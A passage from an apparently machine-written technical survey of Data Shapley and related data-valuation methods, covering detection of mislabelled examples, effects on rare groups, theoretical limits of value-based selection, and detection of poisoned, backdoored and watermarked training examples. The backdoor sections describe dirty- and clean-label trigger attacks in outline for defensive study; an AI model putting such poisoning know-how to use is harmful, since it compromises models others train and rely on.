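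| LossVal, 30 passes through the data | 0.544 | 0.204 |
| KNN-Shapley | 0.355 | 0.250 |
| Data-OOB | 0.244 | 0.186 |
| Data Shapley | 0.212 | 0.191 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.212 | 0.191 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.173 | 0.150 |
| LAVA | 0.099 | 0.329 |

Flagging every example would score about 0.22 at these noise levels, so Data Shapley did not help choose which examples to flag. The switch of model is the most likely reason, because a neural network's accuracy varies with its random starting point, and this variation can easily be larger than the contribution of one example in 1,000. The comparison may also somewhat understate how well the older methods work, since Wibiral and colleagues did not tune the network for each of them and found that Data-OOB did better with logistic regression.

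Their results for regression tasks look even worse, with an F1 score of 0.002 for Data Shapley. But six other methods, including Data-OOB and leave-one-out, had the same score. This suggests a problem with the shared set-up, perhaps in how it separates low values from high ones, rather than a weakness specific to Data Shapley.

How well these methods detect bad labels also depends on the dataset. *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025) compares methods on two image datasets, each with 1,000 examples and 20% of the labels flipped. The Shapley-based methods did very well on Fashion-MNIST, the clothing pictures that Ghorbani and Zou had used, but Data Shapley and especially KNN-Shapley did much worse on CIFAR-10. Some newer comparisons leave out the original Data Shapley method. *KAIROS* (2025), for example, tests a new valuation method against four others, and the only Shapley method among them is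 KNN-Shapley.

KNN-Shapley has held up better, mainly because it is fast. Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines*, extended it to data that goes through several processing steps before training, such as the creation of altered copies. They made half of the labels wrong in datasets that had no known human errors. On census data, their version found wrong labels about as well as TMC-Shapley with 100 random orders, and took 1.5 seconds instead of 611. That is fast enough to recompute the values after each batch of corrections, which is useful because each correction changes the training set and therefore the other values.

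### Cheaper ways to find wrong labels

Data-OOB does well because it checks more directly for wrong labels than Data Shapley does, by measuring whether each label conflicts with what models learn from the other examples. Data Shapley measures how examples affect validation accuracy, and a wrong label often conflicts with similar examples without lowering accuracy much. In tests with nearest-neighbour classifiers, *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) found that this conflict was the strongest sign of a wrong label.

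Specialised label-error detectors use the same signal. Confident learning, one of the best known, compares each label with the predictions of models trained without that example. In Kwon and Zou's tests on 15 datasets, its average F1 score was 0.42, slightly above Data Shapley's 0.411 and below Beta(16,1)'s 0.458, but it needs only a handful of training runs.

Some detectors need just one. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many detectors on images and tables, with both artificial and real errors. The most reliable one works as follows:

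1. Train a model in the ordinary way on all the data, including the wrong labels.
2. On each pass through the data, record the probability that the model gives to every possible label of each example.
3. Average these probabilities over all the passes.
4. Compare the average for the given label with the highest average for any other label. The further the given label is behind, the more suspicious it is.

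This works because a model tends to learn the general pattern first and memorise the exceptions later. For the first few passes, it therefore classifies a mislabelled image of a cat as a cat, even if it ends up reproducing the wrong label. No detector was best in every setting, and the results depended on the type of error, the number of classes and the length of training. Pickler and colleagues did not test Data Shapley. But to justify thousands of training runs just to find wrong labels, it would have to do much better than these detectors, and the benchmark results give little reason to expect that.

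The case for Data Shapley is stronger when the aim is to find the errors that most affect a particular measure of performance. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* compared two kinds of utility. The first counts how many of the nearest neighbours have the right label, and the second counts only whether the final prediction is right. Values based on the first found more of the flipped labels, but many of those labels had little effect on accuracy. Values based on the second instead picked out examples whose removal raised accuracy considerably, though not all of these examples were mislabelled.

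The utility can also measure something other than accuracy. Karlaš and colleagues also used a fairness measure, the gap in error rates between men and women, to decide which labels to check first. Correcting labels in the order that was best for accuracy did not always narrow this gap. Valuing examples by fairness could narrow it, but this worked well only when the values were recomputed after every batch of corrections. A detector that only flags surprising labels cannot account for such a goal.

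### When a clean example is sure to rank higher

The theorem mentioned earlier from *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, by Wang and colleagues, guarantees that no bad example has a higher value than a clean one if swapping bad for clean never lowers the utility. In symbols, the condition is that for every bad example i, every clean example j, and every subset S that contains neither,

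$$U(S\cup\{i\})\le U(S\cup\{j\})$$

The ranking then follows from a formula for the difference between two Shapley values:

$$\phi_j-\phi_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{n-2}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[U(S\cup\{j\})-U(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]$$

Each bracket is the gain from one such swap. The condition rules out negative gains, and all the weights are positive, so the sum cannot be negative. If the swap helps in even one subset, the clean example has the strictly higher value.

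In the earlier three-example case, replacing the mislabelled C with the clean A raises accuracy from 0.4 to 0.7 when the subset contains no other example, and from 0.6 to 0.9 when it also contains B. The average gain of 0.3 equals the difference between A's value of 0.233 and C's value of −0.067.

When the condition holds and there are no ties, deleting the lowest-valued examples removes exactly the bad ones, provided the number of bad examples is known. Wang and colleagues show that the clean examples are then the best possible training set of their size. These results apply to exact values, not to estimates.

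Leave-one-out has the same guarantee. Under the same condition, it cannot rank a bad example above a clean one either, because the difference between their leave-one-out scores is one bracket from the same sum, the one in which S contains all the other examples. But that difference is usually too small to measure. Data Shapley does better in the label-flip tests because it also includes smaller subsets, where the gaps are larger.

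Randomly flipped labels roughly meet the condition because they do not form a pattern. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" conflicts with the correctly labelled photographs of cats and trucks, and a model can learn nothing useful from it. A correctly labelled photograph reinforces the pattern found in the validation set, so replacing the mislabelled one with it will usually improve validation performance or leave it unchanged.

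The condition can still fail for particular subsets. A correctly labelled photograph of a very unusual cat can mislead a model trained on only a few examples, while a mislabelled photograph that resembles nothing in the validation set does no harm. Because the value is an average, a few exceptions do not change the order if the gains on other subsets outweigh them. But in practice, the order is not guaranteed for any given pair of examples.

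Wang and colleagues flipped different shares of the labels in several datasets, then trained a logistic regression on the examples with the highest Data Shapley values. They compared its accuracy with that of 50,000 models trained on random subsets of the same size. The Data Shapley subset was about as good as an average random one when no labels were flipped, and about as good as the best of the 50,000, or better, when many were. Data Shapley separated good examples from bad ones, but was not much use for choosing among good ones.

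The paper also suggests a way to check in advance whether the values are likely to choose good data, by fitting a simple model of the utility. In this model, every example has a fixed weight, and the utility of a subset can only rise as its total weight rises. If the model fits exactly and the bad examples have the lowest weights, the condition holds. Across 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half of the labels flipped, Data Shapley chose better training data when the model fitted well, and its results were unpredictable when the fit was poor. The check requires no extra training because it can reuse the utilities computed for the values. Another theorem in the paper shows that there is no guarantee without some restriction on the utility.

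### Errors that follow a pattern

People usually mislabel examples by confusing similar classes, so the wrong labels for a class tend to be the same. Suppose 40% of the cats in a training set have the wrong label. If the errors are spread evenly over nine other classes, another label will outnumber "cat" among five randomly drawn cats less than one time in ten. If all the wrong labels are "dog", this will happen about one time in three. In a subset where "dog" already has a clear majority, one more wrong label does no further damage and one more correct label may not help, so the gap between the values of clean and mislabelled cats is likely to be smaller than with evenly spread errors.

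A worse problem arises if the validation set contains the same errors as the training set. The condition can then fail systematically, because training examples with those errors improve the measured accuracy. In the earlier five-example nearest-neighbour calculation, where the validation label was correct, the mislabelled example 2 had a value of −0.25 and the correctly labelled example 1 had 0.75. If there are two classes and the validation label is wrong, example 2's value rises to 0.45 and example 1's falls to −0.55.

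Averaging over many validation examples reduces this effect. If 40% of the labels for similar validation examples are wrong in the same way, example 2's average value is 0.03 and example 1's is 0.23. Example 2 still has the lowest value of the five, but a rule that flags negative values would miss it. If more than half of the validation labels are wrong, example 2 ranks above example 1. Splitting one badly labelled dataset into training and validation parts is therefore risky, and it is worth having different people label the validation examples more carefully.

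An extreme case occurs in complementary labelling, where annotators save time by naming a class that an image does *not* belong to. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) studies training sets labelled this way when the validation set has ordinary labels. In the training set, "cat" means "not a cat", so a cat labelled "cat" is an error. KNN-Shapley counts it as a perfect match for the cats in the validation set. Mai and colleagues found that both KNN-Shapley and Data-OOB can give such errors high values. The remedy is to account for the different meanings of the labels when computing the scores.

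The benchmarks described earlier mostly use randomly flipped labels, so they reveal little about how well Data Shapley detects errors that follow a pattern. Kwon and Zou provide some evidence from real mistakes in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They took the ten pairs of classes that people confuse most and treated each pair as a separate task. Beta(16,1) was the best of the valuation methods, but its average F1 score was only 0.225. The low score may be partly due to the photographs, since Beta(16,1) scored only 0.272 on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels. On the three pairs with the most mistakes, all of which pair two kinds of tree, Beta(16,1) scored 0.307 and confident learning scored 0.273.

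Detectors that need little computation can also have more trouble with patterned errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to one similar class, such as from deer to horse. It measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing scores 0.5. Confident learning scored 0.919 on CIFAR-10, where the changes affected half of the classes, but only 0.691 on CIFAR-100, where they affected all of them. The paper's own method, a label-swap audit of the trained model, scored 0.992 and 0.935 on the same examples, even though the model already reproduced almost all of the wrong labels.

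## Does a low value show that an example is harmful?

A negative Data Shapley value supports the claim that an example lowers utility on average. Someone cleaning a dataset may also want to claim that removing the example would improve the model, or that the example is bad data, perhaps because it is mislabeled or was planted, but the value alone does not support either of these claims.

In the three-example case from earlier, the mislabelled example C has a value of −0.067, but removing it doesn't improve accuracy, which is 0.9 with or without it. An example can also have a positive value when removing it would help. Suppose an example changes accuracy by 0.10 when it is added first, by 0.05 on average when it is added to one other example, and by −0.03 when it is added to two. Its value is the average of these changes, 0.04, but a model trained on all three examples would be more accurate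 without it. Accurate data can also have a negative value if it differs from the validation data.

### Good data with low values

Ghorbani and Zou may have found such a case among the 22 British health centres whose data they valued. They trained a random forest to predict colon cancer, using data from 3,180 patients, and the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. They suspected that its patients differed from the rest. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the whole population, but in Nottingham they found no significant age difference between the patients who developed the disease and those who did not. A model trained on Nottingham's patients may therefore put too little weight on age and predict less well elsewhere, even if every record is accurate.

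This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The centres averaged only about 145 patients each, and in a group that small a real difference in age can easily fail to reach significance. Ghorbani and Zou also mapped the values of all 22 centres for three cancers, so one of the 66 values could stand out by chance.

Their experiment with face photographs is clearer. They trained a model to classify faces as male or female, using a training set in which only 21% of the faces were female, and measured utility on photographs balanced by sex and skin colour. Every image with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth showed women. This is probably because the training set already had plenty of men, not because those photographs were faulty. Dropping the negative-valued images and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised accuracy on other balanced photographs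 from 84.1% to 91.5%.

In that experiment, the balanced validation set favoured the group that was scarce in the training data. A validation set with few members of a group has the opposite effect. By linearity, each group counts towards an example's value in proportion to its share of the validation set. Suppose a training example raises accuracy by 0.01 on average for a rare group and lowers it by 0.0003 for everyone else. If the group makes up 2% of the validation set, the example's value is

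$$0.02\times 0.01-0.98\times 0.0003\approx -0.00009$$

If the group makes up 10%, the value is about +0.0007. The example has a positive value only if the group's share is above about 3%.

Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, found low values for rare groups in real data. One of their datasets records whether runs of a climate model crashed, and 8.7% did. The crashes had lower Data Shapley values than the successful runs, although crashes are presumably what a user would most want to predict. Across nine datasets, removing the lowest-valued 20% of examples made the classes less balanced in most cases. In a set of German credit records, removing low-valued examples also tended to reduce the share of women. A variant called class-wise Shapley, which separates an example's effect on its own class from its effect on other classes, largely closed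 the gap between crashes and successful runs. But it can still give low values to groups whose members belong to different classes, such as women among credit applicants.

An analyst can instead include fairness to a group in the utility. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) valued examples by their effect on fairness measures and removed those with the lowest values. Removing about 5% of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, or 10% of the German credit data made the classifier significantly fairer, and accuracy remained competitive. This method can work even if the removed examples contain no errors.

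### Different data, identical values

Even with a representative validation set, the values leave out information that someone would need to predict the effect of removing data. In their 2024 paper on data selection, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three players and a validation set drawn equally from three sources, here called X, Y and Z:

| Players in the subset | Utility in case 1 | Utility in case 2 |
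|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

In case 1, each player holds data from a different source (X, Y or Z). In case 2, players 1 and 2 hold the same data, which covers X and Y, and player 3 holds data from Z. All three players have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. But removing player 1 lowers the utility by a third in case 1 and doesn't change it in case 2. Players 1 and 2 together provide the same utility as players 1 and 3 in case 1, but less in case 2.

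Wang and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise with any list of values. For any two different subsets of the training data, other than the empty set and the full set, there are two utility functions that produce exactly those values but rank the subsets differently. One makes the first subset at least as good as the second, and the other makes it worse.

This is possible because the calculation turns 2ⁿ − 1 utilities into only n values. With 20 examples, more than a million utilities become 20 values. The proof relies on a change to the utilities that leaves every value the same. The change adds a fixed amount to the utility of every subset that contains exactly one member of a chosen group of two or more examples. In any order of arrival, the first member of the group to arrive then gets that much more credit, and the second gets that much less. Each member is as likely to arrive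 first as second, so the changes cancel out on average. Case 2 in the table is case 1 with 1/3 added to the utility of every subset that contains exactly one of players 1 and 2.

The same adjustment, with A and C as the group, can change the effect of removing C in the three-example case. C's value is still −0.067 if every subset containing exactly one of them has an accuracy 0.05 higher than before, or if every such subset has an accuracy 0.05 lower. In the first case, removing C raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95. In the second case, removing C lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85, and C could be a correctly labelled but unusual example that misleads a model trained on very little data and helps one trained on more.

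It follows that no rule based on the values alone can reliably compare two datasets. To make this precise, Wang and colleagues consider any rule for deciding whether one dataset is at least as good as another. They take its chance of being right when the answer is yes and its chance of being right when the answer is no, each for the least favourable utility function, and prove that

$$\text{chance when yes}+\text{chance when no}\le 1$$

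Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The result assumes exact values, so more computation would not change it. It also holds for leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

### When selection by value works

The theorem allows for every conceivable utility function, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. Wang and colleagues also prove that selection by value is optimal for one class of utilities, those that exactly fit the fixed-weight model described earlier:

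$$U(S)=f\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr)$$

Here wᵢ is the weight of example i, and f is a nondecreasing function. For these utilities, the examples with the highest values form the best subset of any given size. As in the proof of the theorem that clean examples rank above bad ones, the proof uses the fact that replacing an example with one of greater weight never lowers the utility.

For this class, an example with a negative value must have a negative weight, so it cannot raise the utility of any subset, and removing it either helps or makes no difference. The original three-example case belongs to the class, with weights of 1 for A and B and −0.5 for C. Case 2 in the table falls outside the class because its utilities place contradictory requirements on the weights. Player 2 alone has a higher utility than player 3 alone, so player 2 would need the greater weight. But adding player 3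 to player 1 gives a higher utility than adding player 2, so player 3 would need the greater weight.

Some real classifiers meet the condition for a single validation example. In a kernel classifier, for instance, the training examples vote on the label, and those more similar to the validation example count for more. Each training example pushes the prediction towards or away from the right label by a fixed amount. That amount differs between validation examples, so accuracy on a whole validation set need not belong to the class.

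Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, start from a similar difference between one validation example and many. They assume that a training example that sometimes corrects the prediction for a given validation example never spoils it, and vice versa. Violations were rare in their experiments. Under this assumption, they prove that the sum of a subset's values is a good guide to whether a model trained on that subset will classify the validation example correctly. When they used accuracy on the whole validation set instead, models trained on subsets with the same total value had a range of accuracies.

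This helps explain why Data Shapley is better at finding corrupted data than at choosing among clean data. A corrupted example tends to hurt predictions for nearly every validation example, so its average value is low. Clean examples help with different parts of the task, and the average does not show which parts. Tian and colleagues propose NASH, a selection method that keeps a separate value for each validation example and gives more credit for helping with those that the chosen data does not yet cover well. NASH chose better training data than Data Shapley in all their experiments, with and without added label errors, and needed no extra training runs.

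The separate values can also help explain a low score. If an example hurts predictions across the whole validation set, it is more likely to be faulty. If Nottingham's records hurt predictions for most patients but improved them for patients from Nottingham, a difference in population would be the better explanation. This comparison requires enough patients from Nottingham in the validation set.

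### How much the choice of utility matters

An analyst could often justify several utilities, and these can give very different rankings. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* compared rankings based on accuracy with rankings based on the F1 score of the model's own predictions. Both rankings used the same learning algorithm, test set and random orders, so only the performance measure differed. The table gives the Kendall rank correlation between them, where −1 means the reverse order.

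| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2Dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

A correlation of −0.47 means that the two utilities rank almost three-quarters of all pairs of examples in opposite orders. The Banzhaf ranking was usually steadier, but its correlations between accuracy and log-loss, a measure that also reflects how confident the model is, ranged from −0.53 to 0.38. Each dataset had only 100 training and 50 test examples, so larger datasets could give different figures. Still, it makes sense to compare several measures before deleting anything, especially since they can all be computed from one set of trained models.

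Data preparation can also affect an example's value. Naggita and LaChance introduced missing values into a dataset on contraceptive use, then tried two common remedies: dropping the affected columns and filling the gaps with estimates. The resulting Data Shapley rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.32.

*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) points out that the values can depend on how the analyst treats very small subsets, a choice that is easy to overlook. For example, an ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution when there are fewer than 100 examples. An analyst could use a different method for these subsets or give them the utility of an untrained model. This choice changes the values without changing the final model. The OpenDataVal software ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever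 the task.

Subsets smaller than a tenth of the training set carry about a tenth of the weight in Data Shapley, and adding an example to one often changes the utility a lot. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) compares these small subsets to the early stages of training, when performance improves quickly and erratically. Beta(16,1), the version of Beta Shapley that was best at finding flipped labels, puts about 80% of its weight on them, so it should be even more sensitive than Data Shapley to how they are treated. The Banzhaf value puts almost no weight on them in a large training set, and Diehl and Wilson found that its ranking changed much less when they altered the treatment of small subsets.

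They tested three choices on five datasets, changing one at a time:

- the size below which a subset counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the training set;
- for regression, whether to use the mean squared error or its square root;
- for classification, whether a false positive cancels out one true positive, one and a half, or something in between.

In a credit dataset, the treatment of small subsets could change the median example's value by about five times the average value. The effect was smaller on a simple filter that dropped the lowest-valued 10% of examples. The filter dropped between 2% and 5% of all examples under some utilities but kept them under others. Because it dropped 10% each time, at least half of the dropped examples were the same under every version of a given choice.

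### Where to set the threshold

Ghorbani and Zou deleted every example with a negative value before retraining, but whether a value is negative depends partly on the utility of the empty set, U(∅). Each example comes first in 1/n of the orderings, where its contribution is measured against U(∅), so raising U(∅) by 0.5 lowers every value by 0.5/n. With 1,000 examples and a final accuracy of 0.9, the average value is 0.0009 if U(∅) is 0, and 0.0004 if U(∅) is 0.5. The ranking stays the same, but some values change from positive to negative.

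Noise in the validation set can have a similar effect. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, it shrank the values and left fewer of them positive. They propose a correction that restores the original share of positive values, but it requires a clean validation set for comparison.

Flagging a fixed share of examples, such as the lowest-valued 10%, doesn't depend on where zero falls, but it flags that share even if the whole dataset is clean. With any cutoff, random error in the estimated values can also put an example on the wrong side.

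If people can recognise bad examples, they can check a sample from each part of the ranking and stop where too few are bad. If they cannot, they can retrain the model without the lowest-valued examples and measure its performance on new data, separately for each group that matters. This directly tests whether removing the examples helps, even if it is unclear what is wrong with them.

### When bad examples are rare

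The cutoff should also depend on how common bad examples are. Suppose a training set of one million examples contains 250 bad ones, the same number as the planted documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A test catches 99% of the bad examples and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

| | Bad examples | Good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 248 | 9,998 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 989,752 |

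The test raises about 10,000 false alarms, and only 2.4% of its flags are right. In general, if a share p of the examples are bad, and the test flags a share r of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

If 10% of the examples were bad, as in many of the label-flip experiments, 92% of the same test's flags would be right. Good results in those experiments therefore do not show that a method can find a few hundred poisoned examples in a million. For half of the flags to be right with so few poisoned examples, the test could wrongly flag only about one good example in 4,000.

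AUC can make a detector look better than it is when bad examples are rare. With a million examples, an AUC of 0.99 means that, on average, about 10,000 good examples look more suspicious than a bad one.

A test with so many false alarms can still save a lot of work. Bad examples are almost 100 times as common among the flagged examples as in the full training set. At one minute per example, a person could check all the flagged ones in about 170 hours, compared with about 16,700 hours for the full set. Deleting them all without checking would remove only 1% of the data, which may do little harm if the false alarms are spread evenly. But if the false alarms are concentrated in a rare group, the model could lose most of its training examples from that group.

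## Can the values find deliberately poisoned and backdoored examples?

Data Shapley can find poisoned examples only if they change the utility. When the utility is accuracy on clean validation data, poison meant to reduce general accuracy usually changes it, but a backdoor usually doesn't, because it is designed not to affect clean accuracy.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, planted eight different backdoors in CIFAR-10, poisoning between 1.5% and 10% of the photographs. The models' accuracy on clean photographs barely indicated how badly they were compromised. It was between 86.2% and 87.1% in every case, while accuracy on photographs with the trigger ranged from 76% down to 11%. The lowest figure is about what a model would score by giving every photograph the attacker's label.

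Some backdoor examples still get low values on clean data, depending mostly on their labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker might add a red square to a photograph of a horse and label it "dog". The photograph is then also mislabelled, and it conflicts with the correctly labelled horses. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the red square only to photographs of dogs and keeps the label "dog". Such a photograph is still an accurate example of a dog, so it may well improve accuracy on clean validation data, in which case its Data Shapley value is positive. The distinction also matters for other defences. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends label checks for dirty-label attacks and finds that clean-label attacks defeat simple label checks.

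*LAVA* (2023) introduced a distance-based method of the same name and compared it with KNN-Shapley and several other scores, all using clean validation images. One test used about 35,900 photographs of German traffic signs. The attack blended a cartoon cat into 1,764 of them and changed their labels. All the poisoned photographs were among the 11,000 with the lowest KNN-Shapley values and among the 5,000 with the lowest LAVA values. KNN-Shapley did far better than chance, although 84% of those 11,000 photographs were clean.

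The clean-label test was much harder. The attack blended one photograph of a cat into 50 correctly labelled frog images, out of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, so that the trained model would mistake that cat for a frog. LAVA had to flag 11,000 images to find 40 of the 50, and the next best method had to flag more than twice as many. Neither test included TMC-Shapley, which would have taken too long on so many images.

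### Watermarks

A watermark is a backdoor that an owner plants to prove later that a model is theirs or was trained on their data. In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Jia, Wu and colleagues tried to find watermarks in training data by their low values, reasoning that watermarks contribute little to predictions on normal validation data. This method works only if most clean examples have values measurably above zero.

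One study tested two kinds of watermark. The first is a pattern, such as a few changed pixels in the corner of an image, together with a new label. In a set of 1,000 clothing pictures, a tenth of them watermarked this way, KNN-Shapley was best at finding the watermarked pictures, and TMC-Shapley did almost as well. This agrees with the label-flip experiments, since the watermarked pictures also had wrong labels.

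The second kind consists of whole images unrelated to the task, such as abstract pictures, each with an arbitrary label. Jia, Wu and colleagues used 10,000 images, mostly handwritten digits, of which 10% were watermarks. The values did not separate the watermarks from the clean images well, because clean images also had low values for some validation examples. A picture of a 7 is useful for recognising other 7s but not 3s, and the average over all validation examples hides this.

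They therefore replaced the average with the highest value that a training image has for any single validation image. An ordinary 7 is very useful for at least one validation image, while an abstract picture is useful for none. This score, max-KNN-Shapley, found more of the watermarks than any other method in the comparison. However, it works by detecting images that resemble nothing in the validation set, so it could flag a genuine but rare image and miss an ordinary photograph with a small trigger patch.

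### Measuring the utility on the attack itself

A more direct remedy is to use a utility that measures the attack's effect. If the defender has some inputs with the trigger, the utility can be accuracy on those inputs. The poisoned examples then get negative values because they cause wrong answers. The utility can also be the model's probability for the attacker's label on one such input, in which case the poisoned examples get high values.

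Suppose that 20 equally effective poisoned examples together raise this probability from 0 to 1, and that the clean examples do not affect it. Each clean example then has a value of 0. By symmetry and efficiency, each poisoned example has a value of 0.05, even if the attack would still work without it. The defender should compute these values separately from those for clean accuracy, because a single triggered input in a validation set of 10,000 would count for only a ten-thousandth of the total.

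The shortcuts from earlier may not work with such a utility. Jia, Wu and colleagues used a training set of 1,000 images of digits, some of them adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to fool a classifier), and a validation set of 100 adversarial examples. The adversarial training images should have had the highest values, since they help a model classify others of the same kind. The researchers estimated the values for a neural network by group testing and compared the ranking with those from KNN-Shapley and Gradient Shapley. The rank correlations were 0.08 for KNN-Shapley and 0.02 for Gradient Shapley. When they averaged the values within 100 groups of images, the correlations were 0.22 and about 0. The reference values were themselves estimates, and the test did not measure detection, but the results give little reason to trust either shortcut when the validation inputs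 come from an attack.

The main drawback of the remedy is that the defender must already have seen the attack succeed. That is a reasonable assumption when someone has noticed that a released model gave a wrong answer to a particular input and wants to know which training examples caused it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) calls this poison forensics. The investigator doesn't need to know the trigger, because the input and the wrong answer are enough to define the utility.

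In screening, by contrast, a developer knows of no failure and wants to find out whether the training set contains anything dangerous. The developer would have to guess the trigger to build the right utility, and a wrong guess would again leave the poisoned examples with values close to zero.

### The average marginal effect

The most thorough test of Shapley-style values for tracing comes from Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. Their score is the average marginal effect, or AME. It is the average change in utility when example i joins a random subset S, drawn in the same two steps as for Beta Shapley: choose a probability p at random, then include each of the other examples with probability p. In symbols,

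$$\text{AME}_i=\mathbb{E}_p\,\mathbb{E}_{S\mid p}\bigl[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\bigr]$$

The result is exactly the Data Shapley value if p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. In their poisoning experiments, Lin and colleagues drew p from a fixed grid of values, which gives a closely related semivalue.

The researchers include different subset sizes because a backdoor's effect may be visible only at some of them. In one experiment, they poisoned 50 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 and trained models on random subsets of the data. The models gave the same wrong answer on a triggered image even when up to half of the training images were left out. The answer changed only for subsets between about 10% and 50% of the full set. The leave-one-out score of every poisoned image was therefore close to zero.

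The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a value of p, build a random subset, and train a model on it. Repeat this for as many subsets as the budget allows.
2. Give the input that went wrong to each model, and record the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer.
3. Code each example's presence in each subset as a number x, equal to 1/p if the example is in the subset and −1/(1 − p) if it is not.
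4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded probabilities from these numbers.

The coding in step 3 makes the regression coefficients proportional to the AMEs. For a given p, the average of x times the utility is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_iU\mid p]=p\cdot\frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid i\in S]-(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid i\notin S]$$

The factors of p cancel, leaving the average utility with i minus the average utility without it. Because the coding gives x an average of zero and makes the examples uncorrelated, one regression can estimate all the effects.

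An ordinary regression would need more trained models than there are training examples. Lin and colleagues instead use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to exactly zero. The number of models needed then grows as k log n, where k is the number of examples with a real effect and n is the number of training examples. With 20 poisoned images among about 50,000, they trained roughly 2,500 models, while a single random order in permutation sampling would require training about 50,000.

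This saving depends on only a few examples having an effect. That is plausible for one strange answer to one input, but much less so for general accuracy, to which nearly every clean example contributes a little. The method is therefore better suited to tracing than to ordinary data valuation. Step 1 also doesn't depend on the incident, so a developer tracing failures could train the models in advance, store them, and repeat only the other steps for each new failure.

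### Limiting false positives with knockoffs

The regression also gives small positive coefficients to some examples by chance. Lin and colleagues use knockoffs to decide how large a coefficient must be to count as more than chance. A knockoff is a fake training example that exists only as a column of numbers in the regression. The column assigns it to subsets at random, in the same way as a real example, but no model trains on it, so any effect it appears to have is noise.

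They subtract the knockoff's coefficient from the real example's, after replacing negative coefficients with zero, and call the difference W. If an example has no effect, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff by a given margin as to beat it. The number of losses therefore gives an estimate of how many of the wins are due to chance. The threshold for flagging an example is

$$t=\min\Bigl\{\tau>0:\frac{\#\{i:W_i\le-\tau\}}{\#\{i:W_i\ge\tau\}}\le q\Bigr\}$$

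where q is the share of false positives that the investigator will accept. If 40 examples beat their knockoffs by at least τ and two lose by at least τ, the estimated share is 2/40, or 5%.

The table gives the results of the main experiments. Precision is the share of flagged examples or sources that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned ones that the method flagged. In some experiments, the players were people or websites instead of single examples. The numbers of models come from the formula Lin and colleagues used to set them.

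| Attack | Ranked | Poisoned | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label feature collision, CIFAR-10 | 4,960 images | 10 | 980 | 96% | 100% |
| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | 49,970 images | 20 | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 50 | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| Flipped labels, handwritten characters | 3,578 users | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
| Trigger, Amazon reviews | 1,000 users | 11 | 2,600, fine-tuned | 99% | 97% |
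| Trigger, ImageNet photographs | 5,025 web sources | 5 | 740, fine-tuned | 100% | 78% |

The first row is the same type of attack as the 50 frogs in the LAVA test. The best method in that test used clean validation data and had to flag 11,000 images to find 40 poisoned ones. In the first row, the validation input was the target of the attack, and almost every flagged example was poisoned. The training set was also only a tenth of the size, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the difference is too large for size to be the whole explanation.

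The scores can also distinguish between attacks. Lin and colleagues planted three attacks in CIFAR-10 at once, with 20 images each. For each wrong answer, the AME identified the images from the attack that caused it, with an average precision of 96% to 97%. SCAn, an outlier detector that needs a set of clean data, put nearly all the poisoned images in one group along with many clean ones.

When poison comes from a few groups of sources, looking for the groups first helps. Lin and colleagues sorted the 300,000 users in a set of reviews into 300 groups and poisoned data in two of them. With 1,500 models, a search by group and then by user found 60% of the poisoned users with almost 100% precision. A direct search over all the users had found none by that point.

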